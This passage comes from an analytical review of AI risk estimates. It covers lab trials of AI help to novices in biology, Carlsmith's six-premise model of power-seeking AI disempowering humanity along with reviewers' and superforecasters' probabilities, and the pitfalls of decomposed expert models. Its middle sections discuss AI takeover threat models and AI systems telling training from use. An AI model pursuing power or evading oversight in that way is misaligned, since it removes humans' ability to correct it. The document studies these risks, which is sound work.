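The trial tested AI systems from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. According to Righetti's post for METR, four new frontier models came out while it was running. Such delays are normal for this kind of research. In medicine, the median randomized trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026). Righetti proposes running large laboratory trials about twice a year. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but Righetti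 argues that skilled staff are harder to find than money.

A reanalysis of the trial's records gives a reason to expect a different result today. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) examined how participants with language models fared at assembling DNA. Laboratory notebooks showed that 27 participants used the wrong materials in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. The obstacle had appeared to be manual skill, because the original analysis counted 56 of 60 participants as choosing the right materials and only 12 went on to succeed. But many had requested both right and wrong materials.

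That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Choosing the materials and method is work done at a computer rather than at the bench, and the language models had often given wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. This estimate covers only one of the three core tasks, and it is probably too high, because people who found the right plan despite bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, better advice might have doubled the success rate on that task without any change in participants' manual skill.

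There is more evidence on written plans, though it measures less of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who had only the internet, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. An odds ratio can sound larger than the change in probability. If 10% of the internet-only group had succeeded, this ratio would imply a 34% success rate with AI, and if half had succeeded, it would imply 82%.

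The institute also found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a language model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But in Active Site's trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. The institute's statement does not include a success rate for a comparison group, so a modeler can't calculate an uplift from it.

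Amazon's study was larger than Active Site's but involved no laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had 527 non-experts plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, some of them using a model version that Amazon had not yet released. Specialists rated the plans without knowing who had used AI. Gupta and colleagues found "material uplift" only for radiological weapons, and the model no longer exceeded their thresholds after further safety training and filtering.

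The negative result for biology depends partly on a strict definition. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least 10% of the rating scale, both when people wrote a plan from scratch and when they revised an existing one. A model that helped only with first drafts would not qualify. The thresholds are stipulated, and the specialists' ratings of a plan's chance of success are judgments, because nobody carried out the plans.

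Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small planning trial that compared the company's new Beam model with Kimi K3, an existing AI model, rather than with the internet alone. This comparison is sensible for deciding whether a release adds to the risk from models people already have, but it cannot show by itself how much help either model gives beyond ordinary web searches. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices, while noting the small sample and one extreme result. Its laboratory trials of more capable models are at an early stage. Researchers have also begun larger trials in other fields, including one on hacking tasks with 157 participants that the UK institute commissioned from RAND (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*).

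AI developers now rate their own systems as more dangerous than the 2025 result would suggest. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put that model in the same category. Anthropic judged that neither model reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

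These classifications are judgments based on a range of tests, not success rates for novices. But they do mean that the 5.2% from 2025 is not a sound estimate for current systems, and that the panel's 0.2% forecast does not take those systems into account. The panel's median prediction for a 2026 repeat of the trial was a 7% success rate with language models. If a repeat found 25%, with the internet-only group still at 5%, the yearly risk implied by the panel's earlier answers would be 0.7%.

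## Multi-step estimates of AI catastrophe

In a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity. He broke the catastrophe into six premises, gave each a probability, and multiplied them. The AI systems that worried him did not exist yet. Nobody can run a trial of this harm like the laboratory trial, which measured one of the steps by which AI could lead to an epidemic.

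### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith calls these systems APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. An APS system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. It makes and carries out plans, and it can predict reasonably accurately how gaining power would affect them. Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any goal, so a "misaligned" system, one whose goals differ from what its makers intended, would have a reason to seek it.

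Each probability below assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
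| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and says he would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. The model lacks the kind of baseline used in the cyberattack and bioterrorism models, because this harm cannot occur without AI.

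### What the numbers rest on

Carlsmith explained how he chose his probabilities in a March 2022 talk, *Video and transcript of presentation on existential risk*. He surveyed himself repeatedly over a period of weeks and looked at the medians and variance of his answers. He also asked himself whether he would rather win $10,000 if a premise were true or if he drew a red ball from an urn with 70% red balls. Both techniques measure his own confidence and provide no data about AI.

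His report does cite evidence, so a useful test for each premise is whether a different measurement would have changed its probability by a known amount. The 65% for premise 1 comes from his forecast of AI progress, which draws on Open Philanthropy's research and on expert opinion. Some of that research may contain measurements, but the report doesn't include the forecast or show how he got from the research to 65%. He invites readers with other forecasts to use their own number.

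For premise 2, he expects planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many tasks. He leaves 20% for the possibility that collections of specialized systems will do the same work. He cites no data on how often companies choose one design over the other.

Premise 3 relies partly on an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans want food, sex and status, and they use contraception. Selecting AI systems for good behavior in training might also produce systems with other goals. The analogy supports this possibility but doesn't provide a rate at which it would happen. Carlsmith says he finds this premise hard to think about.

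Premise 4 has the most figures. Carlsmith compares the $1 trillion threshold with the cost of Hurricane Katrina (about $160 billion), the Chernobyl accident ($770 billion) and Covid-19 in the United States ($16 trillion). These estimates of real losses only help readers picture the threshold. Carlsmith arrives at 65% by weighing the strong incentives to avoid such a disaster against the number of careless developers and the difficulty of international coordination.

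For premise 5, he notes that nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that countries have largely avoided human cloning. He uses these cases to argue that people might correct course in time, but he doesn't count how often societies have done so. He says he hasn't thought very much about premise 6, which is also partly a question of values because it depends on how good a future run by AI systems would be.

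All six inputs are therefore stipulated values. Carlsmith is open about this and calls the numbers subjective and unstable.

### How 5% became more than 10%

By the 2022 talk, Carlsmith had raised his estimate to above 10%, mainly by increasing the probabilities of premises 2 to 5, though he had not settled on new values. He noted the change in the report that May but gave no reason for it there.

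He explains why in a later essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Soon after releasing the report, he noticed that 5% overall and 65% for premise 1 together implied a 92% chance of avoiding this catastrophe if people did build APS systems. He expected to be more worried than that if he faced machines that outperform humans in science, strategy and persuasion. He corrected the estimate by checking his beliefs against one another, and he mentions no new measurement.

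Critics may also have influenced Carlsmith. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, wrote one of the most pessimistic reviews, *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Soares argued that an AI system able to do $1 trillion of damage would probably be able to do far worse. In a reply published with the review, Carlsmith said he had been considering a higher probability for premise 5 for a similar reason.

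Modest increases in the probabilities of four premises can double the total. It rises from 5% to 10% if premise 2 goes from 80% to 95%, premise 3 from 40% to 47%, premise 4 from 65% to 77%, and premise 5 from 40% to 47%. Few people could say with confidence that 47% is a better estimate than 40% for premise 3 or premise 5.

Carlsmith published a rough sensitivity test in a footnote. With low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. He doesn't list the values he used, but six premises at 32% each would give 0.1%, and six at 86% each would give 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

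### Twelve reviewers fill in the same model

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith collected the reviews in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, except one by an economist who declined to make it public. Because the reviewers used the same six premises, their answers work as a replacement test.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
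|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Anonymous computer scientist | >99% | 50% | – | >80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | <0.001% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% | 2% |
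| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| *Carlsmith, 2021* | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
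| Soares | 85% | 100% | 90% | 95% | 95% | 100% | 69% | >77% |

Soares's stated total comes from a three-premise version of the argument, which gave him 77%, and he thought even that was too low. He chose the six values in the table quickly, to the nearest 5%.

The highest total is more than three million times the lowest. The median of the twelve stated totals is about 3%, but the mean is about 17% because a few very high answers raise it. The reviewers are not a random sample of any group, so there is no special reason to treat either average as the right one.

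The next table shows how much each premise contributes. The middle column shows the effect of replacing one of Carlsmith's values at a time with the lowest and highest that a reviewer gave. It leaves out the anonymous computer scientist, who may have misread a question. The last two columns show each premise's share of the spread among reviewers who gave all six values. Because their answers are correlated, each share is the covariance of the premise's logarithm with the logarithm of the product, divided by the variance of the product's logarithm.

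| Premise | Range in the reviews | Carlsmith's total with those values | Share of spread, ten reviewers | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | 10–90% | 0.8–7.1% | 1% | 19% |
| 2. Incentives | 20–100% | 1.3–6.4% | 9% | 4% |
| 3. Difficulty of alignment | 0.1–90% | 0.01–12% | 46% | 24% |
| 4. Trillion-dollar damage | 10–95% | 0.8–7.5% | 7% | 18% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 0.5–95% | 0.06–12% | 36% | 24% |
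| 6. Catastrophe | 50–100% | 2.7–5.4% | 1% | 10% |

Premises 3 and 5 contribute the most to the spread in the reviewers' estimates, whether or not Thorstad is included. His 0.1% for premise 3 is so far from the other answers that it largely determines the result for all ten reviewers. Among the other nine, each premise explains less than a quarter of the spread.

In a sensitivity test that varies one premise at a time, Carlsmith's total never rises above about 12%, but three reviewers reached 30% or more by giving higher values for several premises at once. Lifland agreed with Carlsmith on premises 1 and 6 and at most doubled any of the others, but his total is six times higher.

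The disagreement over premise 5 is partly about what history shows. Soares called Covid-19 a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicted that governments would still fail to stop risky virus research. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling but pointed to the strong reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Both cite real events, but neither has the count of heeded and ignored warnings needed to calculate a rate.

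### The superforecasters' version

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked a group of superforecasters to assess the premises. They answered alone, then challenged one another's reasoning on a shared platform, and made their final forecast updates in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

The median superforecaster gave 80%, 90% and 58% for the first three premises, which multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. The medians for the last three were 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.5%, compared with Carlsmith's 25%. The superforecasters thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that developers would face a hard alignment problem, but much less likely that the result would be a catastrophe. Premise 5 accounts for 65% of the logarithmic difference between the two six-premise products.

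The group's six medians multiply to 0.2%, but its median for the whole argument was 1%. Part of this gap could be due to arithmetic, since the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. Question wording also affected the estimates. The group gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by then. The definitions differ, though Carlsmith questions whether they differ enough to explain such different estimates.

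The superforecasters' estimates were elicited through a more formal procedure than Carlsmith's own, but they contain no more data on AI takeovers. Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response, because the written arguments had not moved him much and he was unsure how far the superforecasters' record applies to questions about the distant future. He had also already accounted for many thoughtful people being less worried than he is.

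### Errors that move together

Suppose that each of six factors could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale their squares add up, which makes the combined error √6 times a single one:

independent errors: 2^√6 ≈ 5.5

errors that all go the same way: 2^6 = 64

The first case gives a range from 0.9% to 28% around Carlsmith's 5.1%. In the second case, halving every premise's probability gives 0.08%. Doubling every probability, capped at 100%, gives 64%, because only premises 3 and 5 can double without exceeding the cap.

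Estimates for different premises can share errors even when each probability is conditional on the earlier premises. For example, someone who is too optimistic about human institutions may underestimate the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5.

The reviews suggest that judgments of these premises are correlated. For the nine reviewers other than Thorstad who gave all six values, the variance of the logarithm of the product is 2.4 times the sum of the variances of the six separate logarithms, which is what uncorrelated answers would have given. One standard deviation is therefore a factor of 6.4 instead of 3.3. Nine people are a small sample, but the pattern fits what the reviewers wrote. Kokotajlo, for example, said that much of the case for optimism depends on society getting suitable warnings, which affects several premises.

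### Does multiplying many steps bias the result?

Soares's main objection to the method is that it pushes the answer down. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain tend to give each premise a probability near 50%. With *n* premises, the product then comes out near 1 in 2^*n*:

six premises: 1 ÷ 64 = 1.6%

three premises: 1 ÷ 8 = 12.5%

Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares points out that Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two results, and he worries that the figure mostly reflects the number of steps. His example of the error is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the presidential nomination. Soares argues that if the first few unlikely steps happen, they probably have a common cause that also makes the later steps likely, so the later probabilities should be close to 100%.

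Carlsmith had anticipated part of this objection. His report includes a version with three premises:

APS systems become feasible (65%) × alignment is much harder (35%) × deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe (20%) = 4.6%

The result is close to the original 5.1%, which counts against the idea that the number of steps alone produced that figure. But he was already used to thinking in six steps, and he deliberately made the versions consistent. A fairer test would give each version to different people who had seen neither.

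Carlsmith also argues that compressing an argument can hide conditions it depends on. For example, a prediction that someone will win the lottery, be struck by lightning and be eaten by a shark on the same day is true only if all three happen. He thinks the AI argument needs at least three separate claims, and that reasonable people can be uncertain about each for different reasons. But he said in the 2022 talk that he was concerned the six premises might be biasing his answer.

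In the reviews, multiplying the premises' probabilities tends to give a lower number than the reviewer's overall impression. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but he stated 65%, partly because of the multiple-stage fallacy. Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4%, but he commented under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he would have expected a couple of percent. Soares and the superforecasters also gave direct estimates above their products. There are no past cases to show whether the product or the impression is closer to the truth.

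The other part of the dispute concerns which outcome has to satisfy many conditions. Carlsmith's report includes versions phrased in terms of survival, but in those versions any one of several failures in the chain is enough to save humanity. Near-50% answers would then push the chance of survival up to 63 in 64. Soares proposes an argument in which survival needs everything to go right:

at least 20 years to prepare (50%) × a fairly easy technical problem (75%) × a competent research culture (60%) = 22.5% chance of survival

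He offers these values as an illustration and does not endorse them. Carlsmith replied that the result depends on whether survival requires all three conditions. If humanity would survive half the time when at least one condition fails, its total chance of survival rises from 22.5% to 61%. If it would survive 90% of the time, the total is 92%. The choice of form therefore greatly affects the estimate, but each form also relies on a judgment about what happens when its conditions fail.

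### Newer estimates, and what evidence could change

A more recent estimate, *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, divides the question into 11 claims, such as whether aligning superintelligent AI is tractable. Its author first calculated a probability of 37.5%, found that far too high, and cut it to 3.38% with a series of discounts for biases and for factors outside the model. These discounts reduced the odds by a factor of 17. The author later raised the estimate, partly by changing the probabilities of some claims.

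The 37.5% also shows that an estimate with many steps isn't necessarily low. If catastrophe required 11 conditions to hold, a total of 37.5% would imply a geometric mean of 91% per condition, compared with 61% for Carlsmith's six premises. But the 37.5% had little influence on the 3.38%, because the author adjusted the result until it seemed reasonable.

Evaluations could inform some claims of this kind. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) restates Carlsmith's argument as a set of closely related claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can measure that ability in existing systems as a proxy, but they would still need judgment to turn the result into a probability of disempowerment.

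The structure of Carlsmith's model limits what evidence about the early premises can do. If progress in AI made premises 1 and 2 certain and nothing else changed, his original total would rise from 5.1% to 9.9%. Incidents could have a larger effect through premise 4, which has a threshold in dollars. If misaligned AI systems caused $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, the first four premises would in effect be settled, and only the last two would remain:

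0.40 × 0.95 = 38%

The corresponding figure is 2% with the superforecasters' medians and 95% with Soares's values. Most of the disagreement would remain even after a disaster on that scale, because it is about how people would respond and whether they could regain control.

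## Judgments built into the structure of the models

Carlsmith's critics questioned both the number of premises in his argument and the probability of each one. Every quantitative risk model involves similar choices about structure. Even with perfect figures for attempts, success rate and damage, the expected loss from hospital break-ins would depend on the modeler's decisions to count only break-ins at hospitals, to treat each attempt as a success or a failure, and to multiply the three averages. Like inputs fixed at a single number, these decisions do not widen the published range.

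### Which attacks to count

Murray and colleagues designed their method to map all possible risk scenarios for an AI model, but modelers have time to quantify only a few. Barrett et al. favored types of attack that have been common and kept only those where they expected AI to help noticeably.

Requiring an AI advantage makes the typical uplift in the nine scenarios larger than in cybercrime as a whole. If AI doubled the losses from attacks that cause 30% of all cybercrime losses and changed nothing else, total losses would rise by only 30%. Favoring common attacks leaves out attacks that AI might make possible for the first time. Barrett et al. give the example of unskilled hackers who attack the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The baseline number of such attackers is zero, so multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero.

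A scenario can also leave out part of the activity it describes. The model of the trade in stolen logins, for example, covers only their use in ransomware attacks, though criminals can use them in many ways.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can help a defender compare countermeasures, but a regulator who wants assurance that risk is below a limit needs an upper bound. Even the lower bound holds only if the estimates for the included scenarios aren't too high, and they may be too high if the modelers ignore defenders' responses.

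### Pass or fail

In the SaferAI cyber models, an attack causes damage only if every step succeeds. In the ransomware baseline, 60% of attempts get into the victim's network, but only 6.4% complete all the steps. The other 53.6% of attempts get in but fail at a later step, so they add nothing to the modeled damage.

At 2,000 attempts a year, the model assigns no cost to about 1,070 failed intrusions. If each cost the victim $50,000 to investigate and clean up, they would add $54 million to the $102 million baseline. The $50,000 is an invented figure, but even modest costs matter when failed intrusions outnumber completed attacks by eight to one.

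What counts as a successful attack can also change as criminals change their methods. Barrett et al. note that the Cl0p ransomware group used to both steal and encrypt its victims' data but now increasingly only steals it. Their ransomware model requires both steps, so an attack that steals the data but fails to encrypt the files counts as a failure. Without the encryption step, the model's success rate would be 8% instead of 6.4%, though victims might pay less.

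Barrett et al. acknowledge that partial success at one step can also affect later steps, for example when an intruder gets in but leaves traces. They treated each step as pass or fail to limit the number of estimates they needed.

### Factors that move together

Multiplying average attempts by average damage gives the average loss only if the two are uncorrelated. In general:

mean of (attempts × damage) = mean attempts × mean damage + covariance

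The covariance is the average product of the two factors' deviations from their means. It is positive when both tend to be high together.

Suppose next year could go one of two equally likely ways. In the first, hospitals turn out to be poor targets, so criminals make 20 attempts and each successful break-in costs $1 million. In the second, hospitals turn out to be lucrative, so criminals make 60 attempts and each success costs $5 million. The means are still 40 attempts and $3 million. At a 5% success rate, the expected loss is $1 million in the first case and $15 million in the second, which averages $8 million. Multiplying the means at the same success rate gives $6 million.

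The $2 million difference comes from the covariance between attempts and damage. Attempts are 20 below their mean when damage is $2 million below its mean, and 20 above when damage is $2 million above, so the covariance is 40. Multiplying that by the 5% success rate gives $2 million.

The opposite pairing is also possible. A wave of attacks might lead hospitals to improve their backups, so that 60 attempts are paired with damage of $1 million and 20 attempts with $5 million.

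| How attempts and damage are related | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Independent | $6 million |
| Lucrative targets attract more attackers | $8 million |
| More attacks lead to better backups | $4 million |

All three rows have the same average attempts, success rate and damage, so a Monte Carlo simulation that draws attempts and damage independently will give $6 million for each, no matter how many draws it makes. A modeler with past records can avoid this error by averaging damage over break-ins instead of over years, because lucrative years, which have more break-ins, then count for more. An expert who estimates each factor separately for a future year has no such records to use.

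The effect of lucrative targets would probably be weaker in the ransomware model than in this example, because ransoms are what attract criminals, and about 80% of the modeled loss is recovery costs, which criminals don't receive.

Barrett et al. allow for some dependence. Experts estimate each step's success rate assuming the previous step succeeded, and each simulation run uses one expert's answers throughout. But in the formula, the number of attackers doesn't depend on the size of the ransom.

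Outcomes within a single step can also depend on each other. An intruder may have to move between machines several times, and Barrett et al. ask experts for one probability that covers all the moves. If an attack needs three moves and each works 80% of the time, the combined probability is 51% when the moves are independent and 80% when a method that works once always works again. Experts have to do this calculation in their heads. The baseline value for spreading to other machines is 65%, which lies between the two.

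Jackson and colleagues say that most current models assume that their factors are independent, and that this is rarely justified. They explain that modelers do this because the number of possible correlations grows quickly. Five factors form 10 pairs that could be correlated, and ten form 45. Touzet and colleagues describe one remedy, a copula, which is a function that specifies how factors move together separately from the distribution of each. But modelers also have to estimate the copula's parameters, and Jackson and colleagues warn that uncertainty about these could defeat the purpose of using one.

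### Defenders and safeguards

Barrett et al. keep defenses fixed while attackers' AI improves, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. This is reasonable for the first months after a new system appears, but a yearly loss estimate also covers the months after defenders start to respond.

In the hospital case, AI raised the expected loss from $6 million to $18 million, partly by doubling the attackers' success rate to 10%. If hospitals responded with measures that cut the rate to 7%, the expected loss would be $12.6 million, and the increase due to AI would fall from $12 million to $6.6 million. Attackers would then adapt too. Touzet and colleagues point out that a phishing group learns from its first 100 failures, so treating its next attempt as independent of the earlier ones underestimates the chance that it eventually succeeds.

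A standard Bayesian network can't represent this back-and-forth, because its arrows aren't allowed to form loops. According to Jackson and colleagues, modelers could instead give each period its own set of variables, or simulate attackers and defenders as individual agents. Both options need many more estimates. Keeping the model static and replacing it often takes less work.

The modelers' assumptions about access to AI also tend to raise the estimates. Barrett et al. give attackers unrestricted use of the AI system, and Halstead and Righetti by default assume that developers release the model for anyone to download, without safeguards. If attackers got past the safeguards only some of the time, the added risk would shrink in proportion while the baseline stayed the same:

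expected loss = $6 million + probability of access × $12 million

A 50% chance of access would give $12 million, but using one probability for all attackers would also be a simplification. Respondents in the worm survey thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. The largest relative increase in Barrett et al. was in phishing by amateurs, so the assumption of full access may matter most there.

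The worm survey also asked about giving trusted defenders the unrestricted model four months before its release. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought that this head start would reduce the risk, as would safeguards on a model that stays under the developer's control, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

### Losses beyond the range

Barrett et al. model damage per attack with a PERT distribution, which has a maximum. They chose bounded distributions partly because these rule out impossible results. But a bound can also exclude losses that are very rare but possible.

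Suppose 99 out of 100 successful hospital break-ins cost $3 million and one costs $500 million. The average is about $8 million, and the single disaster contributes $5 million of it. An expert who has typical break-ins in mind might still give the earlier range of $1 million to $10 million, whose PERT mean of $3.8 million is less than half the true average. Records may not correct the mistake, because a sample of 50 break-ins would include no disaster about 60% of the time. Switching to another distribution that fits the same judged percentiles, as Halstead and Righetti did in their model, would not correct it either.

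The largest plausible losses can be far larger than any past loss. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page describes a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid as a blackout affecting around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack so far. An expert who estimates the damage from sabotaged utilities from past incidents will give such an event little or no weight.

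### Combining the experts

Barrett et al. choose one expert at random, with equal probability, for each simulation run. The mean of the results is therefore the simple average of the expected losses implied by each expert's estimates.

The ordinary average, the median and the geometric mean can all be used to combine estimates while treating experts equally, but they can give different results. Suppose eight of nine experts expect a yearly loss of $100 million and the ninth expects $1.9 billion. The ordinary average is $300 million, the median is $100 million, and the geometric mean (the ninth root of the estimates' product) is $139 million. The ninth estimate triples the ordinary average but doesn't change the median. That expert may have noticed a danger the others missed, or may have misread the question.

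Modelers could give more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. That would help with experts like the ransomware panelist who apparently ignored the baseline. It would help less with the main disagreements, because nobody knows whether skill at questions about past cybercrime carries over to predicting the effects of future AI.

### Asking about the parts or the whole

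Most of these problems arise because modelers split the question into parts. The alternative is to ask experts for the total, as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* did. It asked them for a probability distribution of the severity of harm from each type of risk as a whole.

In a public exchange with SaferAI's modelers, one critic argued that asking experts directly for total losses would probably produce better estimates than calculating them with a formula. Experts can allow for anything that matters, such as gangs moving into a profitable crime, companies strengthening their defenses, or governments stepping in once the damage becomes obvious, while a formula includes only the factors its designers put into it. The critic would still want experts to explain their answers, with explicit calculations where those help, so that others can check the reasoning.

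The modelers said that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily. The critic considered easier agreement a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts combine, and a formula the organizers chose will hide that disagreement.

The hospital table shows how that can happen. One expert may believe that lucrative targets attract attackers, and another that attacks lead to better backups. Both would estimate 40 attempts, a 5% success rate and damage of $3 million per successful attack. The model's estimate would be $6 million and the experts would appear to agree perfectly, although the first expects $8 million and the second $4 million.

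SaferAI's modelers replied that experts may disagree about a total because they are picturing different situations. This could happen in the direct survey. In one of its scenarios, organizations and governments make "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts" to reduce AI risks, and two experts with the same view of the dangers could imagine very different efforts. Narrow questions make it easier for experts to picture the same case. The modelers also doubted that people who estimate a total account for feedback between attackers and defenders any better than a formula does.

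Many of the biosecurity forecasters apparently did not base their outbreak forecasts on their own view of what novices could do, which gives that doubt some support. An expert making a direct estimate can include every relevant consideration, but may not think of them all.

The modelers also argue that only a decomposed model can show how much each factor contributes to the total. This is an advantage, but the attribution depends on the formula. If larger ransoms drew in more criminals, log attribution would assign part of the increase in the total to the number of attackers, even though the larger ransoms caused it.

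The modelers conceded that they might lose whatever they gain from easier questions when they combine the answers. They would like to check the decomposed estimates against direct ones, but have not done so for their own models because specialists' time is scarce and expensive. Halstead and Righetti did collect both kinds of estimate for computer worms, and they judged the direct estimates of yearly damage implausibly high.

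### Experiments on decomposition

Psychologists have tested decomposition on questions with known answers. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper to estimate ten quantities. Some estimated each quantity directly, while others estimated components chosen by the researchers, which are multiplied together to give the quantity. The table shows six of the ten results. An error factor of 2 means that a typical answer was twice or half the true value.

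| Quantity | True value | Error factor, direct | Error factor, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |

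Decomposition improved accuracy for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions and reduced it for three of the four smaller ones. For the large quantities, the median error factor fell from about 27 to about 8. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain as roughly 20-fold, but they subtracted the error factors instead of dividing them. In an earlier study that they reanalyzed, decomposition cut the error factor from 99 to 3 for large, uncertain quantities and raised it from 1.8 to 2.3 for smaller ones that people agreed on.

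They conclude that decomposition helps when the total is large and very uncertain, the parts are easier to estimate than the whole, and errors in the parts don't all go the same way. The question about Argentine immigrants did not meet the last two conditions. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, a later review, also warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

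Yearly cybercrime losses are large and uncertain, so these experiments offer some support for SaferAI's approach. It is less clear that the parts are easier to estimate than the total, because the ransomware experts disagreed widely about quantities such as the number of criminal groups. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to have similar trouble directly estimating small probabilities, such as the yearly chance of an epidemic, but they did not test any such probabilities.

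Decomposition also did little to reduce overconfidence. People who used it thought on average that 33% of their answers were within 10% of the truth, but only 9% actually were. For direct estimates, the figures were 39% and 11%.

The more recent *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people discussed general-knowledge estimates in online chatrooms. In the first, 125 groups of four received no instructions about method, and those that broke the problem into parts were somewhat more accurate. The correlation between decomposition and error was only −0.20, so decomposition accounted for about 4% of the variation in error. In the second, which tested cause and effect with 240 people, groups told to decompose the problem did better than groups told to combine their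 initial guesses. In the third, groups benefited more from decomposition than individuals did.

These groups chose how to break up each problem, so their members could argue about the structure as well as the numbers. SaferAI's experts received a finished structure. The result therefore supports decomposition in general but doesn't answer the critic's objection that the organizers' formula may hide disagreement.

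Other structured methods don't always help. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), analysts trained to compare competing hypotheses step by step were slightly less accurate than analysts who used no set method. The average error fell by 61% when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then combined the analysts' answers.

Risk modelers could look for inconsistencies in a similar way by asking each expert to estimate both the parts and the total. For the ransomware panel, this would have added a few questions to the 50 that each expert answered per round. An expert whose total was far from the product of their estimates for the parts could then explain what the formula had left out.

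Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models with different structures. They argue that agreement among such models increases confidence and that disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. But agreement is informative only about assumptions that differ between the models. If all the models assume that defenses stay fixed, their risk estimates could agree closely and all be too high.

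## Which sensitivity tests the authors report

Few readers will rerun these models, so most depend on the tests that the modelers chose to publish. The table below compares five models on six points. It omits the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys because their respondents estimated the yearly risk directly, which leaves no separate inputs to trace or replace. "Not found" means the publication does not appear to report the item.

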